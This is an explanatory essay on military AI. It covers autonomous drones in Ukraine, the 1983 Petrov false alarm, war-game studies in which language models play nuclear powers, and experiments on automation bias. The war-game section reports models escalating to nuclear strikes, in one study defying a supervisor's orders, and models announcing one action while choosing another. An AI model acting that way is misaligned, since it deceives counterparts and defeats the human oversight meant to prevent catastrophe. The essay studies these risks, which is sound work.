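Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31). With numbers this small, that difference could well be chance.

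In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, Trump loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia by designating it an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Even without Maven, looser rules would probably have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, which is the pattern in the table. But if the new rules alone would have doubled the deaths per strike, an increase of only a third might mean that the software helped.

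The study therefore can't show that Maven led to more civilian deaths, and Shabibi concedes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible". Its more modest finding, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is sound and weakens the claim that AI has already made American strikes safer. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules.

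## Drones that finish an attack without contact: Ukraine

The missiles that hit the school in Minab flew to a building that people had chosen in advance. In the war in Ukraine, engineers on both sides have built small attack drones that can continue an attack after losing contact with their pilots, and a few reportedly choose their own targets. By late 2026, drones that follow a target picked by a pilot were common at the front, but there is much less evidence of drones that pick their own.

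### Why jamming favours autonomy

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone watches video from its camera and sends it commands, both by radio. An enemy can jam either signal with radio noise. The link tends to fail near the target, because hills and buildings block the radio path as the drone descends, and armies place jammers near what they want to protect. If the enemy also jams satellite navigation, the drone can't determine its position.

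Software on board can deal with both problems. A drone can find its way by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, as Tomahawk missiles did in the 1980s, according to a study by the Ukrainian technology site AIN and the Molfar Intelligence Institute. It can also steer itself over the last stretch. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the Russian V2U drones Ukrainians intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile-network modems, but those intercepted in October and November had no means of communication. A drone without a communication link has no signal to jam, but its operators can't call it back.

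Other drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which is immune to jamming and keeps the pilot in control to the end. But the cable's weight reduces the drone's payload and endurance. Bondar explains that onboard guidance gives the Molniya, a cheap winged Russian drone, similar protection without the added weight. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each. Russian forces launched some 2,200 of the later Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, which are more sophisticated and cost around $50,000 each. Guidance software suits armies that use up drones at this rate because it is light and cheap.

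### Following, proposing and selecting

People use the term "autonomous drone" for three arrangements that leave very different amounts of control to a person.

In the first, which can be called following, a pilot locks on to a target and the software keeps the drone pointed at it, so the attack continues even if the link fails. Bondar describes the Molniya's version as quite crude. It tracks a moving object that stands out from the background, but does not distinguish a tank from a tractor.

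Software that proposes targets marks possible ones on the pilot's screen and waits for the pilot to approve one. This keeps a person in the loop, but only while the pilot's link to the drone lasts. After approval, the drone may follow the target by itself.

When software selects the target, people set an area and the kinds of object to attack, and the drone searches for a match. Only this arrangement clearly fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, because in the other two a person has seen the particular target.

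Drones with the same name can use different arrangements. In April 2026, Bondar described the Molniya as a drone that follows a target, but in July Ukrainian investigators reported finding Molniyas that selected targets themselves. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that military rules and procurement developed around hardware that changes slowly, while a software update can greatly expand what a weapon does within a week.

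### What is in use by late 2026

Drones that can track a target are widespread in Ukraine. Soldiers in Ukraine's Khartia brigade say their Bumblebee drones can pick out a particular target, lock on and complete the attack with or without a pilot, according to the news site LB.ua. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), summarising a New York Times report, describes such drones as increasingly common at the front. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarising a later report from August, says that until then both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator had chosen the target.

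Ukrainian units also use software that proposes targets. In an October 2026 report by Radio Svoboda, a user praises a system that detects a target from a kilometre away and draws a square around it when the person may not see it at all. This helps the pilot, but a pilot who approves a square without being able to see what is inside it has confirmed very little. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, University of Edinburgh professor Andrew Hoskins goes further and calls the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under such pressure to defer to the machine. His claim seems too strong for a pilot who can fly closer and look.

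In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a test of drones that select their own targets. By his account, a Ukrainian unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar sent ten quadcopters in mid-2024 to a section of the front three to five kilometres away, where they searched for targets with no connection to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Glavnoe.in.ua reports that pilots then flew other drones over the area and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck". Kokhanovskyy was not there, the government has not confirmed the test, and UNITED24 Media notes that no other evidence for it exists. The army never used the system more widely. Tom's Hardware cites an academic who infers from this that people must have proved more effective,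 but the army may have had legal or political reasons for stopping.

Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to verify the target in the final stage. Officials have talked to drone companies about loosening the rule, according to Tom's Hardware. The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July that Ukrainian forces were also testing drones that select targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, according to Kramer's *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (2026).

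Bondar thinks Russia's V2U has "likely" been used in combat as a fully autonomous weapon. An earlier report by Bondar had said that such weapons were not yet a battlefield reality in Ukraine, according to *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). In the most alarming incident in the newer report, in May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked together. But V2Us intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven. The absence of modems in the autumn is better evidence of full autonomy.

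Published hit rates are scarce, and the best known come from people with ties to Ukraine. Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. UNITED24 Media, which grew out of the government's fundraising platform, wrote in an unsourced photo caption that interceptor drones, which attack other drones, have a success rate of up to 95% with AI. Neither figure measures how often drones hit the wrong target.

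### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators directed the drone towards the station, and its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, selected the final target. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded short of the tanks. Bondar called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone using an autonomous system. Three days earlier, DSnews.ua had reported a warning by a Ukrainian commentator known as Flash that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas widely in the city.

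The evidence is unusually detailed because some of the drones in the attack did not explode. Meduza reports that these drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the half-dozen drones in the group was transmitting. In an unencrypted onboard computer, investigators found pictures of the terrain and code that showed what the drone was supposed to recognise and attack.

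A missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but a drone that flew to a stored picture of a place would not need an antenna either. The case that the drone selected its own target rests on the code, which Ukrainian experts examined. Journalists saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their report does not show the one that killed the three civilians.

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes the deaths as the first that Russia inflicted without a human in the loop. That is true of the last few seconds, but people chose the target, a petrol station in a city, and there is no sign that the software mistook anything for a propane tank. A pilot with a working link might have steered round the building, and would then have blown up the station's propane tanks. The link would also have given someone a last chance to see who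 was there and, if willing, turn away.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Claims that a drone had hunted people on its own go back to fighting in Libya in 2020. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had pursued the retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability. Many news outlets took the passage to mean that an autonomous drone had killed people for the first time.

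The report doesn't establish that. It lists remotely piloted aircraft and autonomous weapons together as having attacked the convoys, so it is unclear which did what. It describes what the Kargu-2 could do but doesn't show how operators used it in a particular attack, and a person can also choose the drone's target. It doesn't identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone cannot attack until an operator presses a button. STM had an obvious interest in saying so, but the panel published no contrary evidence comparable to the code from Zaporizhzhia.

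### How an attack without contact goes wrong

Following and selecting fail in different ways.

| Problem | The software follows a target that a pilot picked | The software selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | The pilot may be fooled before locking on. | Every drone that finds the decoy may attack it. |
| Changed appearance | Smoke or netting may break the lock. | The drone misses real targets or matches the wrong objects. |
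| Fog, snow or low sun | The lock may slip to something nearby that stands out more. | False matches and missed targets both become more common. |
| Surrender | The drone keeps flying at someone who has raised their hands. | The drone may pick out someone who has already surrendered. |
| Civilians nearby | The drone follows its target into a crowd. | The drone may also begin an attack in a crowd. |
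| A change of plan | Nobody can recall it during the last seconds. | Nobody can recall it during the whole search. |

An attacker who hits a decoy usually loses only a drone, but an enemy can place a decoy where the explosion will do harm. The two sides' vehicles are particularly hard to tell apart by appearance in this war because both armies use Soviet-designed tanks and similar civilian pickups. A drone can't identify which side a tank belongs to from its shape alone, so the drone's users have to know that only enemy vehicles are in the search area.

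Surrendering to a drone depends heavily on its pilots being in contact with it. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal described how a Russian soldier near Bakhmut used gestures to surrender to a drone, and Ukrainian pilots watching through its camera spared him and guided him to their lines. If the drone had been programmed to attack people and had no link to its pilots, nobody would have seen his gestures. Engineers could train software to recognise raised hands, but soldiers also surrender by lying down or dropping a rifle, and some are too badly wounded to signal at all.

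### Scharre's argument about risk

Paul Scharre, whose definitions of the human "loop" have become standard, considered the safety of such weapons well before these reports. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) sets aside law and morality and assumes that the weapon works well under most conditions. To control a machine that works unsupervised, its users must be able to predict what it will do in a given environment and correct it when it does something else. Once they lose contact they can no longer correct it, so their control depends on how well they predicted its behavior.

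Scharre defines risk as the probability of a failure together with its consequences, which include all the damage done before a person can intervene. As a rough formula,

expected harm = *p* × *h* × *n*

where *p* is the chance that an attack goes wrong, *h* is the harm that a wrong attack does, and *n* is the number of attacks before someone can step in. An operator who approves each attack may do little to reduce *p*, since people make mistakes too. But if the first shot hits a bus, the operator can refuse the second, which keeps *n* small. Scharre's worst case is an autonomous weapon that goes on attacking the wrong things until it runs out of ammunition, while others of the same type do likewise.

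The drones in Ukraine destroy themselves when they attack, so none can do this alone. Here, *n* is the number of drones that an army launches before it learns what the first ones hit. *n* may be large, because a drone without a link sends back no pictures. Small Wars Journal warns that such attacks may leave few operator logs or video feeds to examine. After the 2024 test, the unit had to send piloted drones to find out what had happened.

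Suppose an army launches 500 drones that select their own targets, and each has a 2% chance of attacking the wrong thing. If the errors are independent, there will be about 10 wrong attacks, and about 19 times out of 20 the total will be between 4 and 16. Now suppose all the drones run software that misidentifies a common type of delivery van as a military truck. If 300 of them come across such a van before anything else, there may be 300 wrong attacks in one day.

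An average error rate can hide this danger. Suppose an army launches 500 drones a day, and a flaw makes them all fail, but only in weather that occurs one day in 50. The long-run error rate is 2%, with no failures on 49 days out of 50 and 500 on the remaining day. A commander who has seen only the good days will think the drones are reliable.

Identical weapons share flaws because they run the same program. Every Patriot battery with the same software, for example, had the clock fault that led to the deaths at Dhahran. People can share errors too. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the system, and anyone who relied on the Minab file would have made the same mistake. Scharre's argument also depends on the operator finding out what each attack did. An Israeli officer who approved a name in 20 seconds, in an army that did not check whom its strikes had killed, was a weak fail-safe.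 But the army could change those practices during the campaign, whereas no one can alter a drone that is out of contact.

### What people can still decide before launch

Once a drone loses contact, human control over it depends only on the limits people set before launch and how well they tested it. Some proposed treaty rules would require such limits.

The type of target matters because civilians own trucks and propane tanks but not self-propelled guns. Limits on the area can also protect civilians. Scharre thought autonomous weapons could probably be used lawfully against military vehicles in places without civilians, such as under the sea, if their users restricted them tightly in time and space. A short section of the front comes closer to these conditions than a city does, although some residents still lived in Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. The drone also has to stay within the area during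 flight, and the V2Us of May 2025 may have left their planned route without anyone redirecting them.

A time limit reduces the number of chances to make a mistake. In the example of 500 drones, suppose that each one meets a civilian vehicle every ten minutes, finds no target, and has a 2% chance of attacking each vehicle it meets. If the search lasts ten minutes, the drones attack about 10 civilian vehicles. If it lasts an hour, each drone's chance of attacking one rises to 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%, and the total rises to about 57.

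Limiting the number of drones launched at once is the best protection against a shared flaw. If the army sends the 500 drones in ten waves of 50 and checks the results after each wave, a flaw can cause at most 50 wrong attacks before somebody notices. Russia launched its drones at Zaporizhzhia in waves, but waves help only if someone examines the damage and is prepared to stop the attack.

A drone that finds no target in time should make itself harmless, for example by disarming its warhead and landing. Some of the drones in Zaporizhzhia came down without exploding, but this was apparently a malfunction, and an unexploded warhead may still go off when someone picks it up.

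These drones are hard to test. To be 95% confident that a drone's error rate is below 2%, testers need about 150 consecutive trials without an error, because a drone with a 2% error rate would pass that many only about 5% of the time. That result applies only to the conditions of the trials, so drones that pass 150 tests in summer may all fail in snow. Testers should also start again after a software update, but armies that change their drones every few weeks to keep up with the enemy will be tempted to skip the new tests.

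### Would the alternatives be less accurate?

Supporters of these drones can reply that a perfect radio link is often not available. The alternative may be a jammed drone or an artillery shell, and either could be less accurate than a drone that guides itself.

Bondar's 2025 figures make this a strong argument for following. At a hit rate of 15%, almost six drones miss for each one that hits, while at 75% only one misses for every three that hit. Fewer stray warheads should mean less accidental harm, though many jammed drones crash in empty fields. An army can get all of this benefit while a pilot still picks the target.

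Such drones also compare well with artillery in some respects. The V2U's warhead weighs up to 3 kilograms, whereas a standard 155 mm shell weighs more than 40, and at long range an unguided shell can easily land 100 metres from its aim point. A shell cannot be recalled either, but it is in the air for a minute or two at most. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour would need 40 minutes to cover 40 kilometres, and much can change on the ground in that time. Shells also fall around a point that a person chose, so an officer with a map can work out who is in danger. A drone that selects its own target endangers anyone in its search area who is near something the software identifies as a target.

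Accuracy is therefore a much weaker argument for letting drones select targets than for letting them follow targets. Supporters would need to show how often drones that select targets attack the wrong thing, and neither army has published that. Selecting clearly lets an army attack places that no pilot can see and launch more drones than it has pilots to fly. A country fighting for survival may want both badly, as Hoskins accepts. But the people launching the drones are least likely to know whether civilians are present in places that no pilot can see.

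## False warnings of nuclear attack and language models in war games

Armies have accepted that nobody can correct some small drones after launch, but governments have been more cautious about nuclear weapons. People who defend that caution often cite a false alarm in the early hours of 26 September 1983. A Soviet computer reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) gives the popular version of the story, in which Petrov may have saved the world. That version leaves out the other people and procedures that stood between the computer and a launch.

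### Sunlight over Montana

Petrov commanded a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, a network of early-warning satellites that the military had accepted for service only nine months earlier. The Soviet Union also had radars around its borders, but they could detect only warheads that had risen above the horizon, which gave leaders at most about 15 minutes to respond. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) write in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellites watched American missile fields for the heat of a launch, in an attempt to extend the response time to perhaps 30 minutes.

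Shortly after midnight a klaxon sounded in the bunker. The computer reported one launch, then more, for a total of five. It raised the warning to "missile attack" and automatically sent it to the command centre of the early-warning army. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that the crew then checked their equipment and software and found no fault. But they could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors for themselves, and it did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the army command centre that the alarm was false.

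The most likely cause was sunlight. Forden and colleagues think the sun, the satellite and an American missile base in Montana had lined up so that high clouds reflected light into the satellite's infrared sensors. Soviet engineers had chosen the satellite's shallow viewing angle to keep natural light out, but near the equinox it let sunlight in. An official commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle.

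### Why Petrov doubted the computer

Petrov later gave several reasons for his judgement. He did not expect a surprise attack, even at a tense time. He thought the United States would begin a nuclear war with a massive barrage, not five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual, although this was weak evidence at first because the radar could not have detected real missiles until some minutes later.

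The computer lacked most of this knowledge. How much the knowledge should count against an alarm depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a surprise attack on any night is one in 100,000, and that the satellites never miss an attack but raise a false alarm on one night in 100. There is then one real alarm for every 1,000 false ones. If only one real attack in 100 would start with so few missiles, while nearly all false alarms show only a few, then among alarms that show so few missiles, there is about one real alarm for every 100,000 false ones.

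Suppose engineers improve the system so that it raises a false alarm on only one night in 10,000. There is then one real alarm for every ten false ones, before taking into account the number of missiles reported. The officer on duty has much better reason to believe an alarm, but almost no experience of seeing one turn out to be false. Podvig lists the low reliability of Soviet warning systems among the things that reduced the danger of nuclear war, because operators knew about it and tended to treat odd signals as malfunctions. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their system, and they fired when it reported a threat.

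### The people above him

Petrov could not launch anything or stop the alarm from reaching his superiors, because the computer had already sent it. Above him were the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. If the General Staff had accepted the warning, its duty officer would have set up a conference call, probably with the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could then have issued a "preliminary command", which would have enabled Soviet missile forces to carry out a launch order. In peacetime the forces were physically unable to do so.

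Before launching, the General Staff would still have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Soviet planners had considered launching on warning alone and rejected it, partly because they were confident that enough missiles would survive an attack to strike back. By 1983 they were preparing to retaliate while an attack was still going on, but that plan also required explosions before any launch.

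Podvig concludes that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Chatham House gives Petrov more credit, because his report calmed a situation that could have led to a preliminary command. Both judgements can be right, because a preliminary command would have been a dangerous step in a tense autumn but still several decisions away from a launch.

Earlier errors support the view that Petrov was not the only safeguard. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting official, and a simulated Chinese missile attack appeared at every higher command centre. The early-warning army called off the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to hit. In the mid-1970s a fault sent about 30 missile-force command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. But the evidence comes mostly from memoirs,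 interviews and semi-official histories, and all the recorded alarms ended without a war.

Petrov had real control over his report because he had a picture to compare with the computer's conclusion, a few minutes to look at it, the training to interpret it and the authority to disagree. Investigators afterwards questioned his conduct, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for a system that its makers had rushed into service.

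The larger protection came from the decision not to launch on warning. An American missile takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, but a government has to decide within that time only if it wants to fire before the first explosion. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, call this shortage of time inherent, unlike the haste that commanders imposed in Gaza, but how much it matters still depends on a government's plans. Russia's published doctrine now allows nuclear use on "reliable data" that missiles are on their way. Podvig suspects that this may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that the basic procedure has not changed.

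### Two fast systems

A false alarm is more likely to escalate when each side can see and react to the other's precautions. Suppose software in one country misclassifies a natural event as preparation for an attack, and officers follow its advice to move mobile missiles out of their bases. The other country's satellites detect the movement, and its software recommends sending up bombers. The first country's software then registers the bombers as confirmation of the original warning. By the time leaders ask what started the crisis, both sides have moved real weapons in response to a false warning.

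If each side responds with a move *k* times as large as the one before it, the *n*th response is *k*ⁿ times as large as the first move. If *k* is 0.8, the tenth response is about a tenth the size of the first move, and the crisis fades. If *k* is 1.2, the tenth response is about six times the size of the first move. Leaders then have ten days to interrupt the escalation if each response takes a day, but only ten minutes if each takes a minute.

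Something similar happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by two financial regulators, an investment fund used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a pace that depended on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1,000 points, much of that within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading stopped the fall in futures prices, and share prices soon recovered most of their losses.

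Nuclear escalation would be worse than the crash in two ways. The exchanges could stop all the traders at once, but no outside body can do that to two armed forces. The exchanges also cancelled the most absurd trades afterwards, and an explosion cannot be undone. However, people would have more chances to stop a nuclear version of the crash. The trading firms had authorised their programs to buy and sell, while the Soviet procedure required several people to agree before anything irreversible happened. Escalation would therefore have to work mainly through alarms, alerts and advice.

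AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from a dialogue between American and Chinese specialists. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a cyber operation, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The people in charge of the response might not know whether anyone had ordered the original act.

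### Language models as national leaders

Governments are already bringing language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into defence work, and researchers have tested how the models behave when they play national leaders. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had models run invented nations that could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models in 2025, including nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders.

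Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate game in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

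At least one side used battlefield (tactical) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic strike on the opponent's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the game's accident rule escalated to all-out war. This rule sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had acted was told. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and the models sometimes tried to exploit them, reasoning that an opponent might now see the model as reckless.

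The scoring helps to explain these rates. In each turn, the side that had escalated more gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but neither side lost points for civilian deaths. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding something, which Payne calls "somewhat alarming". The rules partly explain this, because a side that conceded while its rival stood firm lost ground at once.

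The rules did not determine every outcome, however. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so Payne cannot entirely separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Even so, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have badly underestimated how often it used these weapons when there was one.

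Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether models would hold back from a nuclear strike when almost the only reason to do so was moral. In what the prompt presented as an academic game, nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on its last move. Launching guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. In one scenario, the country would have won without launching, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in, it launched in 93% of runs for English and 37% for Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

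A third study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave the models no score to pursue. Its 151 scenarios put real countries in the leading role, and eight models answered every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, although the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers.

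GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so its results show how much depends on the design.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country through a whole game in which escalation gains territory | In 64% of its games |
| Touchent | Make one move that is certain to win if it launches | In 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
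| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five options, with no score | In under 2% of answers about escalation |

Part of the gap between 2% and 95% comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's figures are percentages of games, and the two sides together made about 31 decisions in an average game. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap has to come from the rules, the scenarios and the models' reactions to each other.

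### From the game to the briefing room

None of the three studies had a model advise a human leader, so they cannot show whether its advice would change a decision. They also had no human players for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work by Lamparth and others that did compare models with national security experts in a US–China war game without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts of what a model would recommend in a real crisis, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

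The models' inconsistency is more worrying for advice than any single rate. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers agreed for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. An aide who asks once gets one confidently explained answer and no sign that another run might have produced a different one. Asking several times would expose the disagreement, but consistent advice can still be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

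The answers also varied with the country the model was advising. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers for North Korea recommended a nuclear threat or strike, compared with 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some countries do rely more on early nuclear threats. But a staff that uses such a model to predict what North Korea will do could mistake a tendency of the model for intelligence about North Korea.

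### Promises about the decision to launch

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The best-known commitment came in November 2024, when US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping endorsed the principle. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reports that the experts' proposals build on that commitment.

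Biden and Xi endorsed a political principle rather than a treaty, and it gives neither country a way to check the other's compliance. Biden has since left office. Other restraints have also weakened. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, but it suggests that AI in nuclear forces may be easier to negotiate about than other nuclear questions. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments now need to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

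Governments may also have a reason to break the promise. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more believable if an automated system would carry it out, because the leader has less chance to back down. In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed a similar system, in which a reserve command post would automatically order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Moscow would have told its enemy when it switched the system on. Too few leaders supported the idea, and the system never ran that way.

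The promises cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government can keep its promise and still use AI almost everywhere else. That decision comes after people or software have processed the sensor data, classified it as an attack, estimated the attack's size and drawn up possible responses. Amoroso and colleagues point out that nuclear states have not ruled out AI for detecting launches or choosing responses. A president who is told that an attack is almost certain and picks one of three options has made the decision personally, even if software produced the whole briefing. The rules that campaigners propose for conventional autonomous weapons would not cover this use of AI either.

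Supporters of AI in early warning say that faster analysis would give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that officers would need the extra time to check the AI's result. A good average record does not show that any particular alarm is real, and image-recognition software can make mistakes that no person would make. People also cannot easily see how such software reaches its conclusions, so *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) argues that they cannot be certain its assessment is right.

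This reply is persuasive only if AI's output takes longer to check than the output of older systems, which officers also have to check. If AI saves six minutes of analysis, leaders gain two minutes when it adds four minutes of checking and lose two when it adds eight. Whether they gain or lose time depends largely on what the officers can see. Petrov could compare the computer's alarm with the satellite's picture. If a program merges satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single probability, a future officer may have nothing to compare it with.

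Governments could therefore extend their promises to cover warnings, by requiring that officers see the raw data and that two different kinds of sensor indicate an attack before an alarm goes to the leadership. A pledge not to launch before the first warhead lands would give leaders more time than any software could. But a government that fears losing its missiles or its leaders in the first strike will be reluctant to make that pledge.

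## Do people catch the machine's mistakes? Experiments

Requiring a person to approve each attack or confirm each warning reduces errors only if that person notices when the machine is wrong. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 20 through, and one who catches 20% lets 80 through. Reviewers also reject some correct recommendations, and if they reject 5% of the 900 correct ones, the army loses 45 valid targets.

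| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Valid targets rejected | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |
| Catches 20% of errors | 80 | 45 | 8.6% |
| Rejects 5% at random | 95 | 45 | 10% |

The reviewer in the last row picks recommendations to reject by chance. Fewer attacks go ahead, but wrong ones still make up 10% of the total. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and *r* the share of sound ones that the reviewer rejects, the share of approved targets that are wrong is

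*e*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)]

which equals *e* whenever *c* and *r* are the same. The number of targets an officer turned down therefore doesn't show that the officer was checking. Someone has to find out which of the rejections were right.

The weaker reviewer prevents 20 wrong attacks but also blocks 45 valid ones. This is better than having no reviewer if attacking a wrong target is more than 2.25 times as bad as sparing a valid one, and few people would deny that it is. Where both mistakes count equally, the reviewer makes things worse, because the program makes 100 mistakes alone and 125 with the reviewer. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports a similar result from five face-matching experiments by Carragher and Hancock. People did better with help from a highly accurate algorithm than without it, but worse than the algorithm alone.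 They overturned some of its correct decisions and missed some of its errors.

### How often people give way

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants learned which features to look for and practised five times with feedback. They then judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden. After most answers they received a second opinion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing, but they decided at random whether its advice was right.

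People changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. Random advice disagrees with a first answer about half the time. If people rarely changed an answer that the advice agreed with, they changed their answer in nearly half of the cases where it disagreed.

The rate was higher in a drone warfare simulation by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children.

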